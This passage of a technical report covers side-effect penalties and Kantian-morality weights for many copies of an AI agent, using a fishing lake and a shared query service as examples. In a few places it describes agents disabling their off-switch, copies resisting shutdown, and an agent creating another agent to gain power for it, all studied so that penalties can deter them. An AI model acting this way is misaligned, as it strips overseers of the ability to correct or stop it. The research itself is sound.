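Suppose the rollout on the invented service has reached 20%. No request has failed, adopters earn 0.400, everyone else still earns 0.200, and the average has risen from 0.200 to 0.240. Extending a straight line through the two averages gives 0.400 at full adoption, more than twice the true value of 0.175. Better analysis of the same outcomes can't correct this error, because a service with room for everyone would have produced the same outcomes so far.

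Farias and colleagues proved a related result in their 2022 paper. It sets a minimum for the variance of any unbiased estimate based on A/B data. Other things equal, each state of the system adds to this minimum in proportion to

(share of time in the state under full adoption)² / (share of time in the state during the experiment).

A state that takes up half the time both in the experiment and under full adoption adds 0.5. If it takes up only 0.1% of the experiment but still half the time under full adoption, it adds 250, so the developer needs about 500 times as much data to learn what happens there. If the overload never occurs during the experiment, no amount of data from the experiment is enough.

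A forecast from below the threshold therefore depends on the model's assumptions about higher loads. Methods based on small changes assume that the system responds smoothly, which it doesn't do at a threshold. Cluster and switchback experiments do better because they create full adoption in one place or for a short time. For example, full adoption in a city with its own clinics can use up the appointments there while the rest of the country has plenty.

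#### Early signals

The developer can often measure how close the system is to its limit before anything fails. At 20% adoption, requests put the invented service's load at 24%, against a limit of 25%, and each further 10% of instances adds 2 percentage points. The developer can therefore calculate that the service will overload once adoption passes 25%, but has to learn the limit from the operator or from a load test on a separate copy of the service.

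The same applies to the lake. With one boat on the harmful policy, the lake still refills to 100 tons every month, so measuring the stock at the start of the month wouldn't reveal the problem. But the amount left after fishing falls from 60 tons to 53, and the lake needs 50 to refill. At 7 tons per adopter, a second adopter would leave only 46 tons, which is too little.

Some outcomes give earlier warning than others. The field experiments above studied people on online platforms, but the fishing simulations that mixed two language models allow a comparison among AI agents. When one of the five boats switched to GPT-4o-mini, the lake still lasted all 12 months, so survival time gave no warning, but the average catch fell from 119.4 tons per boat to 95.9. A straight line through those two figures predicts about 2 tons per boat with five adopters. The actual catch was 20 tons, so this crude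 forecast was too low but correctly predicted a severe drop.

Occasional failures can be a warning too, but mostly in small populations. With 1,000 instances on the invented service, all starting out free, the chance that a round of requests exceeds the limit is about 0.005% with no adopters, 1% with 10% adopters and 21% with 20%. With a million instances, random variation is so small that the chance stays practically zero at all three stages. The developer of a popular agent should therefore look for times when something, such as a news alert, pushed demand unusually high, and check how the service performed.

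### How often the situation arises

Even a good model of the shared service needs an estimate of n_i, the number of copies that would act. Some AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish usage statistics, typically the share of conversations about each kind of task. An outsider can multiply that share by the total number of conversations to get a first estimate.

Suppose people have 50 million conversations a week with an agent, and 0.4% of them, or 200,000, are about legal disputes. If one in 50 of those leads to a court claim, the courts receive 4,000 claims a week, but if one in 500 does, they receive 400. If the courts can handle 1,000 a week, whether they are overloaded depends on the fraction of conversations that lead to claims, which a table of conversation topics doesn't include.

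A weekly total also doesn't show whether requests arrive evenly or all at once. One conversation may lead to a single query or to hundreds, and agents from other companies may be using the same service. Past usage statistics reflect the old policy. If the agent used to refuse to file claims, few people will have asked it to, and the records will understate how many would ask once it agreed.

Logs from a staged rollout are better for this purpose because they record how often adopters meet the situation and what the new policy then does. But early adopters may not be typical. Suppose 10% of users are heavy users, whose copies send a query in 8% of minutes, while other users' copies do so in 1%. The average across all users is 1.7%. If half of the early adopters are heavy users, the average in their logs is 4.5%, and the developer overestimates n_i by a factor of more than two. The developer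 can avoid this problem by assigning users to the rollout at random, or by weighting each type of user by its share of the whole population.

The logs can also lead a developer to underestimate the load at full adoption. Many programs retry failed requests, so a copy that normally sends one request may send several once the service is overloaded. While the rollout stays below the service's limit, few requests fail and the logs contain few retries. Multiplying the logged requests per copy by the total number of copies therefore leaves out the extra retries that an overload would cause.

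## Attainable-utility and reachability penalties under universal adoption

Simulations, mean-field models and staged rollouts help predict the state of the world if every copy adopted a policy. To use such a prediction in training, a developer has to turn it into a number to subtract from the agent's reward. Researchers on side effects measure how much an agent's behavior changes what can still be done afterwards. They use this more general measure instead of total welfare, the natural choice, because for most real systems nobody can write down everything that matters.

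The two best-known side-effect penalties are attainable utility preservation and relative reachability. Both compare the results of one agent's actions with what would have happened if that agent had done nothing.

### Attainable utility preservation

Very different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint on a factory floor hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine stops production of everything it could have made. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, concluded that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the goal its designers intended, even if they described it badly.

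The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect for goal i if it takes action a in state s and then does its best for goal i, with later rewards counting slightly less. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes over all auxiliary goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|.

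The vertical bars mean that a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. To make the result independent of the units of reward, Turner and colleagues usually divide it by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing:

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, no-op).

The agent then learns from the reward

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where r is the reward for the task and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

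Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. Each world could lead the agent to cause one side effect: pushing a crate into a corner it can't be moved out of, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a vase it has just rescued back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet already on its way to someone. The reward didn't account for these side effects, and the auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions.

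| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Looks one step ahead only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Counts losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Compares with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Compares with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

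The full version compares acting with not acting at each step and looks nine steps ahead. The other versions used the same kind of auxiliary goals but failed some tests, so the details of the comparison matter as much as the basic idea. The choice of goals mattered less, since as few as five random ones were enough. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), a single random goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.

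### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure which states of the world an agent can still bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N(x; y)],

where N(x; y) is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over all policies the agent could use to get there. The discount γ is at most 1. If it is below 1, states that take longer to reach have lower reachability. If it equals 1, R(x; y) is simply the best chance of ever reaching y.

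The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

S is the set of all states and |S| is its size. "Current" is the state the agent has brought about, and "baseline" is the state the world would otherwise be in. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach doesn't cancel out one that has become harder to reach. As with λ above, the designer multiplies d by a weight before subtracting it from the reward.

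Averaging over all states solves a problem with an older penalty, which measured only whether the agent could get back to the baseline. That penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a world where a box blocks the way. The agent can't restore the exact starting position whichever way it pushes the box, so the older penalty gave it no reason to avoid pushing the box into the corner, where the box would be stuck. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led it to push the box aside.

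Two other worlds were used to test the choice of baseline. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a belt toward a hungry customer. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, agents took the sushi off the belt, because the world can't return to that state once the sushi is eaten. In the other, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, most versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, so that it would break as it does in the baseline. Comparing acting with not acting at each step avoided both problems.

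### Recent uses

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, for which nobody can compute Q_i. Several weaker models, called overseers, score each action the agent proposes, and the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action. The system chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own rating of the action. It also adjusts λ as it goes along. After each action, λ changes by η(loss − α), where the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the developer will tolerate, and η is the step size.

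In one test, an agent proposed three code changes, the most thorough of which had an even chance of containing a deliberate flaw. With α at 5%, the system accepted flawed code in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55% when it always took the most thorough change. But it solved only 14.3% of the problems, down from 29.0% and not much more than the 12.0% it would have solved by always choosing the cautious default. In a gridworld where animals were common in summer and rare in winter, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable λ and 62 with a fixed λ, with harm in just over a fifth of steps in both cases.

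The method can fail when many copies act alike. Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires every action other than the default to have a penalty above zero. An overseer that reads one database query will probably see nothing wrong with it and give it the same score as sending no query. Δ is then zero, and no value of λ will stop the agent. The overseers would have to score the effect of every copy sending the query. λ also rises only after harm occurs, which is too late for a lake that can collapse only once. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

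Other recent work adapts these ideas. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives, weighted so that safety takes priority over the task. The fourth is a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is an estimate of how reversible an action is. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents received requests for favors that could harm an absent team. A simpler penalty, for harm to that team, lowered the share of such favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favors granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

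### The universalized versions

A *universalized penalty* applies one of these measures to the outcome of universal adoption. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such penalty, but they did not cover blogs or forums, where someone may have proposed one. The formulas below are therefore untested constructions.

The closest published work is *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, in which a team of robots receives a joint penalty for what its members do together, such as blocking a corridor with large shelves. However, the designers already know the joint penalty function or have learned it from human feedback. In the experiments, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so the first few robots add the most and there is no harm threshold.

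The simplest way to universalize attainable utility preservation is to make two substitutions. The joint action (a, …, a), in which every instance does the same thing, replaces the single action a, and what all instances do in the baseline world replaces the no-op:

Σ |Q_i(s, (a, …, a)) − Q_i(s, (b, …, b))|.

Here b stands for the baseline action. This works for identical boats on one lake. But copies that follow the same rule can act differently, so it is usually better to compare policies and let them run for a while. Let s_L(π) be the state after all N instances have followed the policy π for L steps, and let s_L(b) be the state after the same time in the baseline world, where they follow the policy b. Let V_i(s) be the most that anyone could still achieve for goal i from state s. The universalized attainable-utility penalty is then

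AU_N(π) = Σ |E[V_i(s_L(π))] − E[V_i(s_L(b))]| / Σ E[V_i(s_L(b))],

and the universalized reachability penalty is

RR_N(π) = (1/|S|) Σ max(E[R(s_L(b); s)] − E[R(s_L(π); s)], 0).

E is the average over many rollouts. Each difference inside AU_N is the effect of "all adopt π" from the section on simulation, with attainable utility as the outcome instead of, say, the total catch. A developer who already has a simulator therefore needs only a way to calculate V_i or R for the final states. For a large population, a mean-field model can provide those states if it also tracks any shared resource.

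### The two penalties on the lake

This example again uses the lake policy of 15 tons per boat. In the baseline world, each boat takes its usual catch of 8 tons, and the rollout lasts 12 months.

For reachability, the states are the 101 whole-ton levels from 0 to 100, and γ is 1. A level counts as reachable if the fleet could bring the lake to it at any time, before or after a month's fishing. From a full lake, the fleet can reach every level by catching the right amount. With one adopter, the lake refills to 100 tons every month, as in the baseline world, so the penalty is 0. After universal adoption, the lake stays empty and the only reachable level is 0. The fleet has lost 100 of 101 levels, so the penalty is 100/101, or about 0.99.

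For attainable utility, suppose the only auxiliary goal is to catch as much as possible with a single boat that later has the lake to itself for 12 months. Starting with a full lake, the boat catches the most by taking 50 tons a month for 11 months, letting the lake refill each time, and all 100 tons in the last month, for a total of 650 tons. It can still catch 650 tons after one boat has adopted the policy, so the penalty is again 0. After universal adoption it can catch nothing, so the change is 650 tons. Dividing by the baseline of 650 tons gives a penalty of 1.

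Neither calculation used the fleet's actual rewards or a welfare function for the lake. The penalties detect the collapse only because an empty lake is useless for other purposes, which is the reason to use measures like these.

### How far ahead to look

With a rollout of one month, both penalties make the same policy look almost harmless. After one month of universal adoption, the lake holds 50 tons instead of 100. Suppose the single boat then has the lake to itself for the remaining 11 months of the year. From a full lake, it could catch 600 tons. From 50 tons, its best plan is to wait a month for the lake to refill and then catch 550, so the attainable-utility penalty is 50/600, or about 0.08. Without discounting, the reachability penalty is 0, because the fleet can still bring the lake to any level. With a discount factor of 0.99 a month, it is about 0.005, because the upper half of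 the levels takes one month longer to reach.

In the next table, the single boat has a full 12 months after each rollout, so the rows can be compared. In the baseline world, it could always catch 650 tons.

| Months the policy runs | Attainable catch, two adopters | Attainable catch, three adopters | Attainable catch, five adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 628 | 600 |
| 2 | 626 | 568 | 0 |
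| 3 | 588 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Short rollouts underestimate the damage because V_i assumes the best possible behavior for goal i after the rollout ends. An ideal fisher would let a half-empty lake recover, so the measure leaves out part of the damage, even though the boats would actually keep following the policy.

Turner and colleagues found the same weakness in their off-switch test, where the episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two steps. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, disabling the switch in the first step is barely better than waiting, because an agent pursuing that goal could still disable it in the second step. With their discount of 0.996, the penalty is 1 if the comparison assumes the agent waits one step, and 250 if it assumes the agent keeps doing nothing and is switched off.

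A developer can vary L to check whether it is long enough. With two adopters, the attainable catch falls by 8 tons after one month, 24 after two and 62 after three. If the penalty is still growing at the chosen horizon, that is a reason to continue the simulation, even if the penalty looks acceptable.

### Which world to compare with

Replacing the action without replacing the no-op brings back the problem from the beginning of the report. Suppose the developer lets all five boats follow the policy, but compares this with a world in which one boat stays in port while the other four still follow it. The four boats try to catch 60 tons a month. They leave 20 tons in the second month, which doubles to 40, and they catch all 40 in the third. After two months, the reachability penalty is 0.99, because a lake with 40 tons can recover and an empty one can't. After three months, both lakes are empty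 and the penalty is 0. A developer who uses a longer rollout to be careful would conclude that the policy does no harm.

If all instances do nothing in the baseline world, the penalty no longer vanishes in this way, but doing nothing may be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably leads to a crash. With many copies, inaction can be dangerous even if it is safe for each copy alone. One delivery robot that stops in a city is a minor nuisance, but ten thousand that stop at once could block the streets. A penalty for any change from that baseline would then apply to normal driving, and a penalty for losses would not apply to any policy whose results are no worse than blocked streets. In such cases, an established policy known to be safe,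 such as the usual catch of 8 tons, is a better baseline.

The baseline world also needs a starting point. Suppose all five boats have followed the policy for one month and the lake holds 50 tons. If they now return to their usual catch, they leave 10 tons, which double to 20, and they empty the lake the following month. If nobody fishes for one month, the lake refills. A *stepwise* baseline branches off from the present state, so the lake empties in the baseline too. With a rollout of two months or more, taking the last 50 tons therefore adds no penalty. If the penalty counts any change from the baseline, it even penalizes the boats for saving the lake. In a baseline that starts at the beginning, the lake is still full, so the penalty falls to zero if the boats let the stock recover.

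Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, make this argument with an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. If it doesn't close the door, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty counts the vase against the agent when it opens the door and gives it no reason to close the door afterwards. They therefore recommend starting the baseline at the beginning, although this can again lead an agent to return the rescued vase to the belt.

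AU_N and RR_N start both worlds at the beginning of the rollout because the developer is judging a whole policy. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that judging a policy this way allows the agent to undo its own useful work within the period covered, and misses any harm that appears later. They consider some undoing desirable in the short term, as with the open door. For copies of a commercial agent, harm that appears after the rollout is probably the bigger danger.

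### Reachable by whom

Both original measures concern what the acting agent itself can still do. This is a reasonable stand-in for what people can do if the agent is the only one in the world, but a less reasonable one if many parties share a resource. In the lake example, suppose one boat decides its own catch while the other four keep taking 8 tons each. It can bring a full lake to only 85 of the 101 levels, because it can't stop the others from fishing. The penalty for emptying the lake is therefore 84/101, or about 0.83, instead of 0.99. The boat's attainable catch over 12 months falls from 650 tons to 266, but the scaled penalty is still 1 because the collapse eliminates all of that catch.

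When the agents and the people want different things, the result can depend on whose reachability the penalty measures. Suppose copies of an agent reserve every free dental appointment in a region and can cancel or reassign them at any time. The copies can still bring about any allocation of appointments, so their own reachability hasn't fallen, but a patient without an agent can no longer book one.

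In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) measure effects on others directly. They reward the agent for how well others can be expected to do after it finishes. The agent needs to know how likely various goals are, but not exactly who holds them. One version uses the average over these goals, and another the goal that fares worst. A third compares the result with the starting state and gives no credit for improvements. The equivalent for AU_N is to let V_i be what a patient, a fisher or a reader of the database can still achieve.

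The penalty then depends on what V_i assumes the copies do after the rollout. The invented query service fails whenever agents send more than 1,000 queries a minute but recovers as soon as they stop. If V_i assumes that the copies stop, human readers can do everything they could before and the penalty is zero, even though the service was down for the whole rollout. If the copies continue to follow π while the readers try to use the service, the readers can achieve nothing and the penalty is at its maximum. The second calculation is the right one for harm that lasts only as long as the copies follow the policy. A reachability penalty with γ = 1 can't detect such harm if it assumes that the copies stop, because nothing has become permanently unreachable.

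Naiff and Goel also describe a loophole in measures of an agent's own abilities. An agent penalized for gaining power can create a second agent to gain it instead. Copies of one agent could do this without creating another agent, by passing control of a resource to each other. Measuring what all N copies can achieve together would account for these transfers, but would still leave out other agents that the copies build or hire.

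### Losses only, or any change

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility preservation penalizes gains too. Turner and colleagues chose to include gains because disabling its off-switch makes an agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty only for losses gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this by comparing versions of both penalties. With a baseline in which the agent never acts, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and those penalized for any change did not.

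Penalizing gains as well as losses can produce absurd results for a shared resource. Suppose the boats usually take 11 tons each, 55 in total. The lake shrinks from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and is empty in the fourth month. A new policy of 10 tons each would keep it full forever. After a year, the single boat could catch 650 tons under the new policy and nothing in the baseline world. If any change counts, saving this lake gets the same unscaled penalty, 650 tons, as destroying a healthy one. The scaled penalty is undefined because it divides by the baseline value, which is zero. If only losses count, the new policy's penalty is 0.

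One case concerns what people can do and the other what the copies can do, so a developer could penalize only losses in people's abilities but any change in the copies' abilities. The policy that saves the lake would then avoid a penalty if the auxiliary goals belong to the fishers, while a policy under which every copy protects itself from shutdown would still be penalized.

Even a penalty for losses doesn't distinguish important losses from trivial ones. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste may choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Relative reachability has a similar problem because it counts all states equally. On the lake, the penalty is the same for losing the levels from 1 to 50 tons as for losing those from 51 to 100, although only the upper half allows the largest lasting catch.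 Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, possibly with weights learned from people's feedback, but weighting brings back some of the work that the penalty was meant to save.

### How simulation errors enter the penalty

Errors in the estimates of attainable utility have a limited effect on the penalty. Turner and colleagues' proof that their penalty converges implies that if every value is off by at most e, the penalty for k auxiliary goals, before scaling, is off by at most 2ke. If both estimates of the single boat's catch could be wrong by 20 tons, the penalty could be wrong by 40. That error is small when the lake has collapsed and the true change is 650 tons, but large after a one-month rollout, when the true change is 50. Overman and Bayati similarly show that errors in the overseers' scores reduce the gap between harmful actions and the default by at most twice the total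 error.

An error in predicting the state itself can be much worse. If each boat takes 10 tons, the lake refills every month and both penalties are 0. If the simulator has underestimated the total catch by one ton, the real fleet takes 51 tons a month and empties the lake in the sixth month, so the true penalties are 0.99 and 1. A 2% error in the catch has moved the result from the lowest possible value to nearly the highest. Better estimates of V_i can't prevent this, because they are applied to the wrong predicted state of the lake. The developer can at least repeat the calculation with slightly higher and lower catches. If the penalty changes sharply, the policy is too close to a harm threshold for a single estimate to be useful.

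The order of the calculation also matters when outcomes vary by chance. Suppose the lake collapses in one rollout out of ten and is full in the others. The average attainable catch is 585 tons, which gives a penalty of 65/650, or 0.1. If the developer averages the stock first, the average is 90 tons, and a single boat could catch 640 tons from a lake with that stock. The penalty is then only about 0.015, because a lake with the average stock is healthy and the calculation no longer reflects the collapse.

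Taking the absolute difference separately for each pair of rollouts causes the opposite error. If the stock ends at 50 or 100 tons with equal odds in both worlds, the policy has no effect, but two independent rollouts will differ half the time. The attainable catches are 600 and 650 tons, so the average difference is 25 tons. AU_N averages the values in each world before comparing them, which avoids most of this false penalty. With 100 independent rollouts per world, about 3 tons of it remain on average. Using the same random seeds in both worlds would remove the rest in this example.

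## How much weight to give the result, and who bears it

A universalized penalty measures the harm that all N instances do together, but training adjusts each instance's reward. The developer therefore has to decide how much of the joint harm to subtract from one instance's reward.

### Charging the same harm many times

In a variant of the invented query service, more than 1,000 agent queries in a minute make the service useless to its human readers, who lose 10,000 units of welfare in total, but the agents still get their answers. All 5,000 copies send a query every minute. If an answer is worth 1 unit to a copy's user, the users gain 5,000 units in total and the policy is worse than sending nothing. If an answer is worth 3 units, they gain 15,000 and the policy is better than sending nothing.

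| What each copy pays for | Charge per copy | Sum of all charges | Verdict if an answer is worth 1 | Verdict if an answer is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole harm | 10,000 | 50 million | reject | reject |
| Its marginal effect | 0 | 0 | accept | accept |
| An equal share (1/N) | 2 | 10,000 | reject | accept |

Only assigning each copy an equal share of the harm gives the right answer in both cases. Assigning every copy the whole harm deters too much, because it compares one user's gain with everyone's loss. The developer could avoid this by also crediting each copy with the whole gain of 15,000.

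Charging each copy for its marginal effect deters too little when the service is well over its limit. It deters too much when the service is just one query over, because each of the 1,001 copies is then charged for the whole harm and the charges total about 10 million.

The equal share works because it puts gains and losses on the same scale. Let r(π) be the average reward of an instance when all N follow π, and let H(π) be the harm to everyone whose losses that reward leaves out, compared with the baseline world. The score

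r(π) − H(π)/N

is total welfare per instance, so for a fixed N it ranks policies in the same order as total welfare.

H must not include losses that are already in r. On the lake, if every boat adopts the 15-ton policy, each boat's yearly catch falls from 96 tons to 25. If the reward comes from a 12-month simulation of the whole fleet, it already includes this 71-ton loss, and a penalty of another 71 tons would count it twice. In that case, the penalty should cover only harm to other people and harm after the 12 months, such as an empty lake the following year.

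The attainable-utility and reachability penalties need a further step because they are fractions, not amounts of welfare. Losing the whole lake gives each boat a penalty of about 1 regardless of fleet size, so with a fixed weight λ the total penalty grows with the fleet. A developer can avoid this by setting λ to the estimated welfare loss from losing the whole lake, divided by the number of boats, N.

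Dividing the penalty equally among the copies can still fail if the developer bases it on actual events instead of on the policy. Suppose the service becomes overloaded and the developer subtracts 2 units from the reward of each of the 5,000 copies. A copy that sent nothing loses as much as one that sent a query, so the penalty does not train either to hold back. The developer has to calculate each share from a simulation in which every copy follows the policy being tested, so that a more restrained policy gets a smaller penalty.

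### Mixing "only me" with "everyone"

Economists have studied decision makers who give some weight to both questions, what happens if only I do this and what happens if everyone does. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, wrote their utility in a two-player game as

(1 − κ) u(x, y) + κ u(x, x).

Here x is the player's own strategy, y is the other player's, and u is the player's own payoff. The first term is what the player gets, and the second is what the player would get if the other did the same. The weight κ, the *degree of morality*, runs from 0 to 1. At κ = 0 the formula is the one-copy test, and at κ = 1 it counts only the payoff under universal adoption. κ describes what the player cares about, so a κ above zero doesn't mean the player expects others to do the same.

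Suppose two agents share a server. Each can compress its requests, which lowers its own user's payoff by 1 and raises the other user's by 3. If both compress, each user gets 2. If neither does, each user gets 0. If only one does, its user gets −1 and the other user gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since an agent that considers only its own user's payoff never compresses.

If the other agent compresses, compressing is worth (1 − κ) × 2 + κ × 2 = 2, and not compressing is worth (1 − κ) × 3 + κ × 0 = 3 − 3κ. If the other agent doesn't compress, compressing is worth 3κ − 1 and not compressing is worth 0. In both cases, compressing is better when κ exceeds 1/3, which is the agent's loss from compressing divided by the other agent's gain.

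With other payoffs, the switch can be gradual. In Alger and Weibull's example, mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection 3, defecting alone 7 and cooperating alone 2, and players may randomize between the two actions. When both players have the same κ, neither cooperates until κ passes 1/4. The probability of cooperation then rises to 2/3 at κ = 1/2 and to 1 at κ = 2/3.

#### Where κ might come from

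Alger and Weibull's main result is about how preferences evolve. They assume that people meet in pairs, that nobody can see anyone else's preferences, and that preferences spread when they lead to higher payoffs. Under some technical conditions, players whose κ equals the *index of assortativity* resist invasion by any rare newcomers who would behave differently. The index measures how much more likely people with a rare preference are to meet their own kind than everyone else is to meet them. If people meet completely at random, the index is zero and selfishness is stable. If children copy one parent at random, a child with a rare preference has an even chance of sharing it with a sibling, so the index among siblings is 1/2.

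A developer can choose κ using arithmetic similar to that behind the result, though the result alone doesn't determine it. If a fraction s of the parties an agent deals with are copies of it, releasing policy x changes what those copies do while the rest keep following y, so the average payoff is (1 − s) u(x, y) + s u(x, x). Setting κ = s therefore gives the true effect of the release, if the others don't react. A higher κ deters the agent too much, because the agent gives up gains for the sake of cooperation that won't happen, and a lower κ deters it too little.

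With more than two parties, the method of mixing also matters. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) uses a version in which each of the others independently switches to the player's strategy with probability κ. A boat on the lake whose only goal is its own yearly catch gets 180 tons instead of its usual 96 if it alone adopts the 15-ton policy, and 25 tons if there are five adopters. These figures assume that when there are too few fish, the boats split them in proportion to what each tried to catch. A simple mixture of the two outcomes, (1 − κ) × 180 + κ × 25, falls below 96 only when κ is above 0.54.

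Two adopters are enough to ruin the lake, leaving each with 57 tons for the year. If each of the other four boats switches with probability κ, the expected catch falls below 96 tons once κ exceeds about 0.23. The simple mixture leaves out the cases where only some of the others switch, so it deters too weakly when a few adopters can do most of the damage.

#### Estimates for people and for GPT-4o

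Measuring κ is difficult because altruism often leads to the same choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, separated the two with games where one player moves first. Their 136 subjects played 18 such games, including prisoner's dilemmas and trust games. Each subject had an equal chance of either role, chose moves for both roles, and stated what they expected others to do. Someone with a high κ may entrust money to a partner who will probably keep it, because they would have returned it in the partner's place. Someone who cares only about actual payoffs ignores what they would have done in the other role.

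In this draft, the median κ was 0.18 and the mean 0.24, after the researchers excluded 27 subjects with extreme estimates. Fosgerau and Weibull cite a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.14 from the published 2024 version, so the figure depends a good deal on the analysis. A person with either mean κ would not compress requests in the server example.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave the same games to GPT-4o. As first mover in the prisoner's dilemmas, it cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. Yet its estimated κ was 0.05, half the 0.10 that the same method gives for people, because it cooperated about equally often whatever the payoffs were. It seemed to follow a fixed rule of cooperating rather than work out what would happen if both players did so.

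The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of the best choices for a player with κ = 0.5, and its estimated κ rose to 0.41. They trained a second version on 400 examples of purely selfish choices, and its κ should have moved toward zero but rose to 0.17. Training can therefore shift a model's κ, but a developer can't yet set it precisely. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the small reasoning models in the same study almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemmas.

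#### Roemer's version

The economist John Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium* leaves players' preferences alone and changes how they compare options. *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia, 2025) describes a player who, when considering a change, assumes that everyone else would make an equivalent one. A crew deciding whether to catch 10% more compares the present with a lake where every boat catches 10% more. At κ = 1, the two approaches sometimes predict the same behavior, according to *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024).

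Salonia points out that the predictions of both depend on how one labels the actions. Suppose one copy uses server A, which is first on its list, and a second copy sees the same two servers in the opposite order. The copies will use different servers if acting alike means "use the first server on the list", but the same server if it means "use server A". Testing a policy in a simulation avoids part of this problem, since the policy's code determines which description applies.

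### Harm that the formula misses or counts again

In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, n consumers decide whether to buy a product, and each purchase does harm z that everyone bears equally. A buyer gives that harm the weight

1/n + κ(n − 1)/n.

In a population of n = 5,000, a selfish buyer counts only 1/5,000 of the harm z from her purchase. A buyer with κ = 1 counts all of z, because she imagines bearing 1/n of the harm from each of n purchases. If all n people reason this way and buy, the amounts they count add up to nz, the total harm. Universalizing doesn't double count the harm here because each buyer considers only her own share of it.

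For the same reason, the formula misses harm the chooser doesn't feel. Fosgerau and Weibull say that such harm doesn't enter the buyer's moral calculation. John's motor oil kills the fishermen's fish but never lowers his own profits, so the formula would permit it at any κ. A seller who asks what would happen if its rival charged the same price would favor the monopoly price, since u includes profits but not the customers' losses. Yet Lu and colleagues found that their moral version of GPT-4o charged less than the selfish version in a pricing game, contrary to the formula's prediction. For AI agents, the remedy is to subtract each copy's share of outsiders' losses, H(π)/N, from u.

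A tax or fee can double-count harm that buyers already take into account. Suppose each purchase does 10 cents of harm, and buyers know this and have κ = 0.4. They already hold back as if they paid a 4-cent tax, so adding a 10-cent tax makes them forgo worthwhile purchases. Fosgerau and Weibull show that the best tax is then (1 − κ)z, where z is the harm per purchase, or 6 cents here. If the government returns the revenue to everyone and buyers know it, the best tax is the full 10 cents, because a buyer who imagines everyone buying also imagines everyone receiving the refund, which offsets the harm.

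If a public service charges agents for queries and the fee already covers the harm, a developer who also penalizes the agent for the universalized harm would deter it too much. The simulated outcome of universal adoption should therefore include the fees and what the operator does with the money. It should also include any caps, because under a firm cap on emissions, more demand raises the price of permits but not the emissions. Fosgerau and Weibull find that if the cap is tight enough, even moral buyers who understand it can behave as selfish ones would.

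### Measuring the joint harm and dividing it

A developer who can observe the agents at work doesn't need to imagine everyone acting alike. *RECON*, the method in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, measures the harm that a team of robots does together and divides it among them:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task, ignoring side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for all the plans together. If it is within a set tolerance, the plans stand.
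3. Otherwise, a second central program examines each robot's *counterfactual neighbors*. These are possible states that differ from the actual one only in features that matter for the side effect and that this robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. The program finds the lowest joint penalty among them.
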